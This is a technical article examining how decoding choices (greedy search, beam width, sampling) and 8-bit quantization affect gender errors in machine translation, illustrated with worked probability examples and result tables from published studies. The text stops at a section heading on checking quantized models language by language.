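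Suppose the model leans strongly towards the masculine when translating "That physician is a funny lady". For the first word, it gives *Ese* a probability of 0.8 and *Esa* 0.2. After *Ese*, it gives *médico* 0.5 and *doctor* 0.4, and after *Esa*, it gives *doctora* 0.9. The rest of the translation calls the person a *mujer* (woman), which fits *Esa doctora* better than *Ese médico*, so the model gives it a much higher probability after the feminine beginning.

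| Beginning | Probability after two words | Probability of the rest | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ese médico* | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.120 |
| *Ese doctor* | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.096 |
| *Esa doctora* | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 |

The correct translation is the most probable one, but greedy search rules it out at the first word. A beam of 2 keeps both *Ese* and *Esa* at the first word, but then fills its two places with *Ese médico* and *Ese doctor*, so it also loses the feminine translation. A beam of 3 keeps *Esa doctora* as well, and the search finds the correct translation.

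The model has already processed "lady" in the source before it writes the first word, but greedy search chooses that word without seeing the rest of the translation, where the gender mismatch appears. A wider beam helps only if it keeps the feminine beginning until that point, and if the model penalizes the mismatch enough to cancel the masculine beginning's higher initial probability. The output of the four commercial systems that wrote *Ese médico* and then *dama* or *mujer* suggests that the penalty is often too small.

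A wider beam can also replace a correct feminine translation from greedy search with a masculine one. In "The physician sold her own car", the Spanish for "her own" is the same as for "his own", so the rest of the translation fits either gender. Suppose the model gives *La* a probability of 0.55 and *El* 0.45. After *El*, *médico* has a probability of 0.9, while after *La*, *doctora* has 0.5 and *médica* 0.4. Greedy search produces *La doctora*, with a combined probability of 0.275, but a beam of 2 finds *El médico*, at 0.405. The feminine was more probable overall, but its probability was split between two synonyms. If models split probability this way more often for women in some jobs, because the words for them are rarer in the training data, wider beams would tend to favor men. That is only a conjecture, but it shows that theory alone can't settle whether more search is fairer.

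### From a beam of 5 to greedy search

These are the SimpleGEN results for the unaltered model with both kinds of search. The rows for all men, all women and the gender gap are calculated from the published figures for the four groups.

| Occupations with the correct gender (%) | Spanish, beam 5 | Spanish, greedy | German, beam 5 | German, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in male-stereotyped occupations | 88.2 | 86.6 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
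| Women in male-stereotyped occupations | 41.7 | 42.8 | 31.6 | 29.7 |
| Men in female-stereotyped occupations | 48.1 | 48.2 | 52.3 | 54.0 |
| Women in female-stereotyped occupations | 69.4 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 51.5 |
| All men | 72.6 | 71.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| All women | 52.5 | 52.8 | 41.7 | 38.2 |
| Gender gap (points) | 20.1 | 18.9 | 24.0 | 27.7 |
| Stereotype gap (points) | 36.7 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |

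In Spanish, accuracy hardly changed, moving by at most 1.6 points for any group, and accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences rose from 44.2% to 44.9%. In German, accuracy changed by less than 2 points for three of the groups but fell by 6.0 points for women in female-stereotyped occupations. Accuracy for women as a whole fell by 3.5 points while accuracy for men barely changed, so the gender gap widened by 3.7 points.

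Renduchintala and colleagues nevertheless concluded that greedy search did the least harm in terms of gender bias of all the speed-ups they tested. They based this on the stereotype gap and on the difference in accuracy between male- and female-stereotyped occupations, measured separately for each gender. All of these differences shrank in both languages. In German, the difference for women fell from 25.9 to 21.8 points only because accuracy dropped more for women in female-stereotyped jobs (6.0 points) than for women in male-stereotyped jobs (1.9). The measure of bias therefore improved even though accuracy fell for both groups.

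The 6-point loss amounts to 31 of 518 sentences. If the two searches gave different results on a tenth of the 518, the standard error would be about 1.4 points. The loss would then be far outside the noise, and the changes in the other seven groups would be well within it. But the 518 sentences cover only seven occupations, with 74 sentences each, so a change in how the model translates a single occupation could account for all 31.

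The measured loss for women could come from synonyms missing from the printed German dictionary. For a female nurse it accepts only *Krankenschwester*, so a switch to *Krankenpflegerin*, which is also feminine, would have counted as a loss. However, men in the same seven occupations gained 1.7 points, as one would expect if some feminine forms had become masculine. Even if all seven occupations had moved against women, 2 of the 128 possible combinations of signs would give a result that extreme. The loss is probably real for this model and these job titles, but seven occupations are too few to say much about women's jobs in general.

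An engineer with access to the translations can find out much more by listing every sentence in which the word for the occupation changed between beam 5 and greedy search, sorting the list by occupation, and noting whether a feminine form was replaced by a masculine one, another feminine one or a wrong word.

*First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) cites the study as showing that very shallow beams make gender translation less accurate, a stronger claim than the study's figures support. Over all the sentences, accuracy fell by 1.6 points in German, which fits the claim, but by only 0.3 in Spanish. The study also tested only beam sizes 1 and 5.

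### From a beam of 4 to a beam of 20

If small beams harmed women because they search too little, large beams should help. Saunders and colleagues ran ordinary beam search with sizes of 4 and 20 on WinoMT, translating from English with a Transformer for each language:

| | German, 4 | German, 20 | Spanish, 4 | Spanish, 20 | Hebrew, 4 | Hebrew, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy (%) | 60.1 | 59.0 | 47.8 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
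| Men's F1 minus women's | 18.6 | 20.1 | 38.4 | 40.7 | 21.1 | 22.5 |
| BLEU | 42.7 | 42.3 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 23.8 | 24.0 |

With five times as many candidates, accuracy fell slightly in all three languages and the advantage for men grew. If a tenth of the 3,888 results changed, the standard error would be about 0.5 points before allowing for related sentences, so the individual drops of 0.7 to 1.4 points are not very convincing. They are a little more convincing together, because all three languages moved the same way. At the least, the larger beam didn't make the translations fairer.

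The n-best lists help explain why. Saunders and colleagues picked five WinoMT sentences at random and printed the four best German translations of each. Two of the five sentences were about women, and all four translations of both turned the woman into a man. For "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend", every translation uses the masculine *der Makler* for the broker, and one makes the client a woman. Otherwise, the translations on each list differ mostly in synonyms and tenses.

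A few synonyms are enough to fill a beam. One of the sentences is about a developer who was unable to communicate with a writer. The model could translate "writer" as *Schriftsteller* or *Autor*, and "was unable to" as *konnte nicht* or *war nicht in der Lage*. Those two choices make four combinations, which are the four translations on the list, and the genders are the same in all four. Five such choices make 32 combinations, more than enough to fill a beam of 20. Changing a person's gender usually means changing an article, a noun and sometimes a pronoun together, and if the model gives the new gender a low probability, all the versions with that gender rank below those that only swap synonyms.

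Five sentences are a small sample, but another experiment in the paper tests the same thing on all of WinoMT. For each sentence, the researchers gave a program the correct gender, and it picked a translation with that gender from the list whenever there was one.

| Gender accuracy (%) | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam 4, most probable translation | 60.1 | 47.8 | 47.5 |
| Beam 4, best gender on the list | 66.5 | 53.9 | 52.0 |
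| Beam 20, most probable translation | 59.0 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Beam 20, best gender on the list | 74.3 | 63.5 | 59.3 |

At a beam size of 4, the candidate translations included a correct one for about one in six of the German errors, one in nine of the Spanish and one in twelve of the Hebrew. At a beam size of 20, they included one for 37%, 32% and 23%. The larger beam found more correct translations but didn't output them, because the model scored a translation with the wrong gender higher.

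Researchers distinguish search errors, where the program outputs one translation although the model scores another higher, from model errors, where the model gives a bad translation the highest score. A wider beam can repair only search errors. In 15% of all the German sentences, the output still had a gender error at a beam size of 20 even though a correct alternative was on the list. These are model errors, so a still wider beam would not remove them.

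### When more search makes things worse

Wide beams do clearer harm in models that handle many languages, which sometimes produce output in the wrong language, called off-target translation. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Yang, Lee and Tadepalli, 2024) tested a model trained to translate between English and ten other languages by having it translate directly between pairs of the other languages, which it had never done in training. From German into French, 23.1% of the output was in the wrong language at a beam size of 5, 31.7% at 10 and 41.4% at 20. The average over twelve directions rose from 22.9% at 5 to 31.3% at 20, and only Estonian to Romanian improved.

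Nearly all these failures were either copies of the source or translations into English. Yang and colleagues traced the translation of a French sentence into German to see how an English output could come to rank first. The first English token had a probability of only about 3%, but each English token after it was easy to predict. A beam of 5 dropped the English version after a few steps, while a beam of 20 kept it long enough for it to rank first by the seventh step.

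For example, if a German version starts with a probability of 0.5 that is multiplied by 0.6 at each later step, and an English version starts at 0.03 and is multiplied by 0.9, the English version is ahead after seven more steps. The same mechanism rescued *Esa doctora* in the earlier example. Keeping an improbable beginning in the beam helps if the model is right about what follows, but it does harm when the model is overconfident.

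The damage also varied widely between language pairs. Off-target output rose only from 1.6% to 1.9% from German into Romanian, but from 39.9% to 62.7% from French into German. A smaller beam could make a model like this both faster and fairer between languages, although Yang and colleagues did not test beams smaller than 5.

### Searching or sampling

Saunders and colleagues cite a second paper, which found that beam search amplifies gender bias compared with sampling, in which the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy search and beam search both look for a probable translation instead, so this finding doesn't contradict the claim that very shallow beams harm gender accuracy.

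Sampling has a temperature setting, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the feminine form a probability of 0.4 and the masculine 0.6. At a temperature of 1, it writes the feminine 40% of the time. At 0.5 that falls to 31%, and at 0.2 to 12%. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy search, which here always writes the masculine.

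*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared sampling with beam search for German to English. Where the human translation had "she", the system produced it in 35% of cases with sampling and only 4% with beam search. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search also replaced these words with male pronouns more often than sampling did, and never replaced male pronouns with them.

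We can't tell from these numbers how search affects a normal system, because the two systems were not equally trained. Search gives much better BLEU scores than sampling, and the researchers wanted to compare the two at the same score, so they stopped training the beam-search model early. It had completed a third of one pass through the data and reached 16.2 BLEU, the score the fully trained model got with sampling. With full training, beam search would have scored about 14 points higher. A model that has seen so little text may not have learned when to write "she". The model was also a convolutional network, an older design than the Transformer.

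The fully trained models in the same paper are better evidence, though the effect is smaller. Lowering the temperature and then switching to beam search pushed the output towards whichever gender was more common in the training data. That meant more male pronouns in translations from German and French into English, and more *sie* in translations into German. *Sie* is very common because it means "they" and the polite "you" as well as "she". Search seems to favor frequent words, which benefits men when the frequent word is male.

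Luo, Cherry and Foster (2024), in *To Diverge or Not to Diverge*, avoided both problems by using beam search and sampling with the same fully trained Transformers. They studied grammar instead of gender, measuring how often a translation keeps the structure of the English source. Human translators into French kept it for 37.9% of the words compared, and beam search kept it for 44.7%. Sampling from the same model kept it less often than the humans did. The model had therefore learned to vary its grammar, but beam search removed much of that variety.

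The effect was strongest for structures that translators keep a little less than half the time. This is as expected, because always choosing the likelier option changes a near-even split much more than a lopsided one. However, beam search also favored the source structure where human translators seldom used it, so it wasn't just choosing the most frequent option. Luo and colleagues suspect that this effect comes from the design of the models, and consider it different from the amplification of social stereotypes.

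If gender behaves similarly, the choice of decoding method matters most for sentences where the model gives masculine and feminine forms nearly equal probability. Sampling can identify these sentences. Staliūnaitė and colleagues drew 128 translations of each WinoMT sentence and grouped them by the gender of the occupation. If 70 translations of a sentence were masculine and 58 feminine, a small change could alter the output, so an engineer could check such sentences first.

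Sampling still isn't a good remedy, because it would narrow many gaps partly by adding errors for people whom the system now translates correctly. If a model gives the correct form for a female nurse a probability of 0.9, greedy search always chooses that form, while sampling gets it wrong one time in ten. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) also found less bias with beam search and greedy search than with sampling, though in a different task, where language models freely continued short prompts. But the texts produced by search were also much more monotonous, with 349 different words in one comparison against 2,074 for sampling. Blander text gives bias fewer chances to appear, but a translation system can't avoid choosing a gender by using blander words.

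### Beam size and temperature in language-model translators

Language models often generate text by sampling, so engineers who use them for translation have to choose between sampling and beam search. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared the two methods on several such models, including TowerInstruct. Beam search with a beam of 5 was considerably slower than sampling at a temperature of 0.7 but consistently gave better translations. The paper did not measure how either method affected the translation of gender.

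In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) ran the broadest recent test of beam size. They tried sizes of 1, 3, 5 and 7 with NLLB-200 and with Tower+ 9B, a language model trained further for translation. When NLLB-200 translated from English into 124 languages, wider beams gave better translations on average, but only about half the languages were translated best with a beam size of 7. Using one beam size for every language therefore suits some languages better than others.

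The evidence is mixed on whether greedy search harms low-resource languages most. Widening the beam from 1 (greedy search) to 7 led NLLB-200 to produce translations to which it assigned higher probability, and this gain was larger for languages with less data. Tower+ showed the same pattern for languages that its developers had not specifically trained it on. But the gain in quality, measured by overlap with a human translation, was slightly larger for languages with more data. A more probable translation is not necessarily better, especially in a language that the model handles poorly. The properties of the languages explained only 9% of the differences in quality gain.

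There is little evidence on gender for these newer translators. Manna and colleagues found that when the source used "they", Llama 2 chose the masculine for 85% of the Italian occupations with a detectable gender, and TowerInstruct for 75%. They did not vary the search or the temperature. With greedy search, a model that always gave the masculine a probability of 0.51 and one that always gave it 0.99 would both produce only masculine forms, so such figures can't show how strongly a model prefers the masculine, or how much a different setting would change its output.

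*ConGA* (2026), another study of English to Italian, also found a masculine default in language models. The researchers ran the models at a low temperature and left the effect of higher temperatures to future work. The closest evidence comes from *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), which tried temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and found that most models kept the same preferred way of translating culture-specific terms. Gender might be just as stable, but it could also change more easily because the choice is between two word endings.

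Systems increasingly add search in ways other than widening the beam, such as sampling many complete translations and using a quality metric to choose among them. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, sampled 1,024 translations per sentence from four language models, including a small version of Tower+. With that model, about 60% of sentences had almost all of their possible improvement by 128 samples, while others kept improving. Sentences tended to gain most when the model was least certain of its next word.

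The study did not look at gender, but the method changes how the gender in a translation is chosen. One common version picks the translation that is most similar, on average, to all the other samples. If 80 of 128 samples make the physician a man, the chosen translation will probably do so too. Cutting the number of samples to save time would make the gender less predictable from one run to the next, without necessarily making it more masculine. To test such a system, an engineer would have to translate each sentence several times at each setting and compare the averages, because a single run would mix the effect of the speed-up with random variation between samples.

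## Testing 8-bit quantization for gender errors

Unlike greedy search, quantization shifts the model's probabilities a little, because the model now computes them from rounded numbers.

### Rounding numbers to 8 bits

An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values. Symmetric quantization, a simple and common method, uses the 255 values from −127 to 127. It needs a scale *s*, which is the size of one step:

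s = largest absolute weight / 127

q = round(w / s)

ŵ = s × q

Here *w* is the original weight, *q* is the integer the program stores, and *ŵ* is the value the model uses in place of *w*. In the following invented example, the largest absolute weight is 1.27, so one step is 0.01.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.01 | Stored integer | Value used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 50.0 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
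| −1.270 | −127.0 | −127 | −1.27 | 0 |
| 0.034 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.03 | −0.004 |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.01 | +0.002 |
| −0.263 | −26.3 | −26 | −0.26 | +0.003 |

No rounding error is larger than half a step. A network layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the products, so the errors partly cancel. With inputs of 1, 0.5, 2, −1 and 1, the original weights give a sum of −0.338 and the rounded ones −0.345.

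One unusually large weight makes the rounding much coarser. If the second weight were −12.7, the rounding step would be 0.1, and both 0.034 and 0.008 would round to 0. Per-channel scales limit this effect by giving each output of a layer its own scale, so a large weight affects only the rounding of weights that feed the same output.

Quantizing only the weights saves memory, but to use fast integer arithmetic, the program also has to quantize the activations, which are the numbers the network computes for each sentence. Nobody knows these in advance, so engineers often set the scales from the values that sample text produces, a step called calibration. A range that covers the largest value can make the steps too coarse for the rest. If nearly all activations lie between −4 and 4 but a few reach 40, a range wide enough for all of them gives steps of 0.31. A range of 4 gives steps of 0.03 but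 cuts the few large values down to 4. Engineers can choose the range that gives the smallest average squared error on the sample text. Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020), in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, describe an 8-bit workflow that kept accuracy within 1% of the original on all the vision, speech and language networks they studied.

Individual outputs can change even when the average does not. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested image classifiers and found that 8-bit versions with the same accuracy as the original model changed 2.4% to 4.1% of its decisions. Versions calibrated on two different samples of 256 inputs disagreed with each other about as often.

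### How rounding can change a gender

A decoder gives every token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model is translating "My sister is a physician" into Spanish and has written *Mi hermana es*. In this simplified example, *médica* and *médico* are each one token. Rounding lowers the score of *médica* by 0.06 and raises the score of *médico* by 0.08.

| | *médica* | *médico* | Lead of *médica* |
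|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, original model | 2.10 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Near-tie, quantized model | 2.04 | 2.08 | −0.04 |
| Confident choice, original model | 4.10 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| Confident choice, quantized model | 4.04 | 2.08 | 1.96 |

Counting only these two words, the probability of the feminine falls from 52% to 49% in the near-tie, so the translation uses the masculine word for the sister. In the confident case it falls from 89% to 88% and the translation stays the same. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) gives the exact condition for the leading token to stay ahead, which is that its lead over each rival must be larger than the amount by which rounding moves that rival relative to it. That amount is 0.14 in this example.

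Measurements on other tasks also suggest that quantization mainly changes close decisions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined two models that choose between given answers. For one of them, questions on which the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16% of the test, but they accounted for 98% of the answers that changed in one 8-bit version and all of those that changed in another. For the second model, neither 8-bit version changed any of the 19,233 answers to which the original gave a probability of at least 0.9. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* found that a narrow margin predicted which decisions would change in quantized models that kept their accuracy, but not in those that quantization had damaged more seriously.

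Near-ties don't by themselves explain why women would lose more than men, because a near-tie can also flip from wrong to right. Random flips harm one group only if its correct answers tend to win by smaller margins. In this invented example, half of all the narrow choices flip:

| Out of 100 sentences | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the original model | 42 | 88 |
| Of these, correct by a narrow margin | 12 | 4 |
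| Wrong by a narrow margin | 4 | 4 |
| Correct in the quantized model | 38 | 88 |

In this example, quantization makes six correct translations about women wrong and fixes two wrong ones, while for men it makes two wrong and fixes two. This could happen in a real system if the model scores the correct feminine form only slightly higher than the masculine one. The studies of quantized translation systems did not measure these score differences, so this remains a possible explanation.

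Random flips alone may also not explain a drop in accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that a language model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions had larger margins than its wrong ones, so quantization changed the wrong answers more often. If the same is true of gender choices, random flips should raise accuracy for a group that the model usually gets wrong. In the extreme case, rounding would make every choice between masculine and feminine random, and a group's accuracy would rise from 42% to 50%. When accuracy falls from such a low level, it seems more likely that rounding systematically shifts the scores towards the masculine, or that the model produces more words that the test doesn't recognize.

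An engineer can test which explanation is right by recording the scores of the masculine and feminine forms in both models. Both models need the same preceding words, since a different article would change the scores of the noun after it. If the feminine form's average lead shrinks in sentences about women but the masculine form's lead stays the same in sentences about men, the rounding shifts scores toward the masculine. If both average leads stay the same and only choices between forms with close scores change, the near-tie explanation is probably right.

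### Spanish and German in the 2021 study

Renduchintala and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization saved about as much time in German (40%) as in Spanish. BLEU fell by 0.5 points in Spanish and by 1.1 in German. These are the SimpleGEN results, with the rows for all men, all women and the gender gap again calculated from the four groups:

| Occupations with the correct gender (%) | Spanish, original | Spanish, 8-bit | German, original | German, 8-bit |
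|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in male-stereotyped occupations | 88.2 | 88.0 | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| Women in male-stereotyped occupations | 41.7 | 37.2 | 31.6 | 24.6 |
| Men in female-stereotyped occupations | 48.1 | 48.1 | 52.3 | 46.8 |
| Women in female-stereotyped occupations | 69.4 | 67.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 |
| All men | 72.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 61.8 |
| All women | 52.5 | 48.8 | 41.7 | 34.7 |
| Gender gap (points) | 20.1 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 27.1 |
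| Stereotype gap (points) | 36.7 | 38.4 | 28.0 | 30.0 |

In Spanish, 8-bit quantization lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for women and by only 0.1 for men. Quantization and greedy search both lowered Spanish BLEU by half a point, but greedy search left women's accuracy almost unchanged. Comparing BLEU scores alone would have missed this difference.

In German, accuracy for women fell 7.0 points in both female- and male-stereotyped occupations. The equal losses point more to a stronger masculine default than to stronger stereotypes as the main effect of quantization, because stronger stereotypes should have made the loss smaller in female-stereotyped occupations, or even produced a gain. A stronger masculine default should also have helped men in female-stereotyped occupations by turning some wrong feminine forms into masculine ones, but accuracy for these men fell 5.5 points. Something else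 must have lowered accuracy as well, probably mistranslations or words missing from the dictionary. Accuracy for men fell 3.9 points overall. If this general damage lowered accuracy for women by the same amount, the remaining 3.1 points are the additional harm to women.

The losses for women amount to 49 of 1,332 sentences in Spanish and 93 in German. If a tenth of the results changed, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, so both losses are too large to be noise from individual sentences. We can be less sure that they apply to occupations in general. As with greedy search, the losses could come from a few job titles. One badly affected occupation in each stereotype group could account for the whole loss in either language. Averaging over three training runs makes this less likely, because the same occupations would have to be affected in more than one run, or very badly in one.

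### The same speed-up in a much larger model

Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, tested the largest version of M2M-100, which has 12 billion parameters and 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers. They rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits with the method of Wu and colleagues, using per-channel scales for the weights and choosing ranges by squared error. For comparison, they pruned the model, setting 30% or 45% of the weights in each layer to zero.

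They tested gender with WinoMT in ten target languages. Their main measure, ψ (psi), compares the F1 score for men, *f*ₘ, with the one for women, *f*_f:

ψ = (fₘ − f_f) / (fₘ + f_f)

ψ is 0 if the two scores are equal and 1 (or 100%) if the score for women is zero. Because the difference is divided by the sum, the same difference gives a higher ψ when both scores are lower. With scores of 70 for men and 50 for women, ψ is 20/120, or 16.7%. With 40 and 20, it is 33.3%. ψ can therefore rise even if the difference doesn't grow. If both scores in the first example fell by 3 points, ψ would rise to 17.5%.

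The second measure, ψ* (psi-star), shows how far the model's behavior depends on stereotypes:

ψ* = |ψ on anti-stereotypical sentences − ψ on pro-stereotypical sentences|

An unfair model can still have a low ψ*. A model that translated everyone as a man would have a ψ of 100% on both kinds of sentence, and so a ψ* of 0.

| Version of M2M-100 | Average BLEU | ψ (%) | ψ* (%) | Word-sense bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
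| Original | 22.44 | 17.36 | 16.51 | 72.4 |
| 8-bit quantization | 22.31 | 18.24 | 15.53 | 74.0 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 20.95 | 21.65 | 19.52 | 72.4 |
| 45% of weights pruned | 15.12 | 29.03 | 20.80 | 74.1 |

Quantization raised ψ by 0.9 points and lowered ψ* by 1.0. Mohammadshahi and colleagues call both changes negligible, although they write in their abstract that compression amplifies gender bias. That claim fits the pruned models much better, since removing 30% of the weights raised ψ by 4.3 points and removing 45% raised it by 11.7.

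The results for the ten languages make the effect of quantization look small but perhaps not zero:

| Target language | ψ, original (%) | ψ, 8-bit (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 29.06 | 32.65 | +3.59 |
| Hebrew | 7.98 | 10.39 | +2.41 |
| Italian | 22.46 | 24.71 | +2.25 |
| Ukrainian | 39.02 | 40.93 | +1.91 |
| Czech | 7.91 | 9.78 | +1.87 |
| French | 13.86 | 15.43 | +1.57 |
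| Spanish | 5.77 | 6.01 | +0.24 |
| Polish | 18.20 | 18.24 | +0.04 |
| German | 6.48 | 6.23 | −0.25 |
| Arabic | 21.01 | 18.07 | −2.94 |

ψ rose in eight languages. If each language were equally likely to move up or down, at least eight out of ten would move the same way about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a shift towards men. The original values in this table average 17.18, slightly below the published 17.36, which would make the average rise 1.1 points instead of 0.9.

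The fall in ψ* comes almost entirely from Ukrainian, where it dropped from 11.39 to 2.54 while ψ rose. The Ukrainian model therefore became more even between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences but more biased towards men overall. Over the other nine languages, ψ* fell by an average of 0.1 points.

Quantization worsened the translation of ambiguous words more consistently. The English noun "shot", for example, can mean a gunshot, a photograph or a drink, and a translator has to pick the right meaning from the context. Mohammadshahi and colleagues tested this with DiBiMT, which covers five target languages and has four measures, all of which are worse when higher. Two average the model's errors over rarer senses and over words with more meanings. The other two count how often the model wrongly chooses a more common sense, or the most common one. After quantization, the average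 of the four measures rose from 72.4 to 74.0. It rose in all five languages, by 0.5 points in Chinese at the least and 3.3 in Italian at the most.

The quantized model was about as biased on word senses as the one with 45% of its weights pruned, although the pruned model had lost a third of its BLEU score and the quantized one less than 1%. All four measures rose, but the two error averages rose most, so the model was making more mistakes with word senses, not just choosing common ones more often. In German and Spanish, quantization raised word-sense bias by nearly 2 points but hardly changed ψ, even though choosing an unusual sense and choosing the feminine for a mechanic both require the context to outweigh a more common option.

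### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include German and Spanish, so we can compare their results for these languages on one scale. If we assume that every occupation the 2021 models did not translate correctly got the other gender, quantization raised ψ from about 6% to 8% in Spanish and from about 11% to 15% in German. In M2M-100, ψ rose by about a quarter of a percentage point in Spanish and fell by about the same amount in German.

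The quantizer may be the main reason. M2M-100 lost 0.6% of its average BLEU score, while the 2021 models lost 1.5% in Spanish and 4.0% in German. Renduchintala and colleagues don't say how they set the scales or whether they also rounded the activations, but the German loss is large for 8 bits. Coarser rounding would affect more than the near-ties, which would explain why accuracy also fell for men in German. It would less easily explain the Spanish results, where accuracy for men barely fell.

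Size may also matter, since a network with 12 billion parameters has more redundancy than one with six encoder and six decoder layers. The difference between the tests may matter too. A model that often fails to link WinoMT's pronouns to the right person has fewer correct feminine forms to lose, and SimpleGEN covers so few occupations that a few words can change the result. Separating these explanations would require running both tests on both models, each quantized in the same two ways.

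*Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) reports that 8-bit quantization of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, affected male and female speakers equally but widened the differences between languages. However, the test compared speakers by gender and did not examine the choice between masculine and feminine words.

### What quantization does to bias in language models

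No published study appears to have tested a quantized language-model translator for gender errors. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* compared such translators at several precisions but measured only general translation quality. Manna and colleagues measured gender accuracy but did not compare precisions. The closest evidence comes from studies of social bias in quantized language models, which test question answering and text generation, mostly in English, rather than translation.

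In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of bias tests. Quantization was 3 to 11 times as likely to change an uncertain answer as a confident one. When they trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, quantization changed more of the answers. This supports the near-tie explanation, although the extra training may have altered more than the models' certainty.

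With 8-bit weights, about 2% of the bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. The changes were about as likely to reduce bias as to increase it. Larger models were not consistently more stable, which makes size a less likely explanation for M2M-100's small gender effect.

Changes for different groups also cancelled out. Across all the models, the share of biased answers fell by 1.1 percentage points for questions about short people and rose by 1.6 for questions about men. In the quantized versions of Qwen2.5 14B, the share fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 for men. On one set of conversations, 21% of the responses switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall score. This figure is an upper bound, because Hua and colleagues found that the program that classified free text tended to overcount changes.

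Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, come closest to the problem of translating gender. They tested four models with seven kinds of quantization, and one of their tests was WinoBias, an English forerunner of WinoMT in which the model has to say which person a pronoun refers to. The difference in accuracy between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences tended to grow, while the difference between men and women generally changed by less than 3 points. In the 2021 translation models, by contrast, the gender gap changed more than the stereotype gap. The results may differ because an English pronoun test doesn't require the model to produce a feminine noun.

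Most of the 8-bit versions stayed close to the originals, but not on every test. In one test, BBQ, the questions are about two people from different social groups and don't give enough information to decide between them, so the correct answer is "unknown". Llama 3.1 8B had a bias score of 3.8 on these questions, while its three 8-bit versions scored between 5.3 and 5.9. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that rounding activations as well as weights generally had a stronger effect than rounding only weights. Because "8-bit" can refer to either method, an engineer should test the exact version that will run in the product.

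Rath and Maliakkal (2026) compared five precisions in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, using the same kind of BBQ question. They asked each of 12,148 questions five times, with slight randomness in how the model chose its answers. The table shows how many of the questions with no stereotyped answers from the original model got at least one after quantization.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
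|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

The increase at 3 bits is too large to dismiss, but the 8-bit figures may be due to chance. A question with no stereotyped answers in the first five attempts can get one in the next five even if the model hasn't changed, and questions selected for having no biased answers can only get worse. Asking the original model the same questions again with new random seeds would show how many such changes to expect without quantization. The 3-bit models also answered "unknown" less often. That part of the effect has no counterpart in translation, since a translator into Spanish, for example, usually has to choose a gender anyway.

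Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, tested 50 combinations of model and quantization method on BBQ. Quantization reduced the number of biased answers in 26 of them, but in 20 of those 26 the model also said "unknown" more often when the text did give the answer. In the clearest case, an 8-bit version of the small model SmolLM2 1.7B, biased answers fell by 15 points and unwarranted "unknown" answers rose by 16, while accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. In translation, the closest counterpart to an "unknown" answer is an inconclusive result, so a translation system that garbles more feminine occupations could likewise seem to misgender fewer women.

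The effect of quantization also depended on the wording of the prompt. Paxton and colleagues worded each question in five ways, and quantization moved the number of biased answers in the same direction under all five wordings in only 14 of the 50 combinations. An engineer testing a language-model translator should therefore compare the original and quantized versions under several wordings of the translation instruction.

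Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested open-ended writing instead of fixed answers. Two large models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, continued articles that opened with a stereotype, and another language model judged whether they challenged it. The share of answers that challenged the stereotype fell by about 1 percentage point in the 8-bit versions and stayed within 5 points of the original down to 4 bits per weight. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points, partly because some versions only repeated the prompt. An earlier abstract of *QuantiBias* called increased bias the main side effect of quantization, but the current version reports a serious loss only in the most compressed models.

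Ferrara also measured how many bits each file actually used. Two versions labelled 3-bit stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight because they kept parts of the network at higher precision. Two translation models with the same label may therefore have lost different amounts of information, so a gender result for one may not apply to the other.

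## Checking quantized models language by language

A multilingual translation model uses the same weights for all its languages, so rounding the weights can harm any of those languages, possibly some more than others. The gender tests can't show this because they cover only a few languages, most of which have plenty of training data.

### Comparing each language with itself

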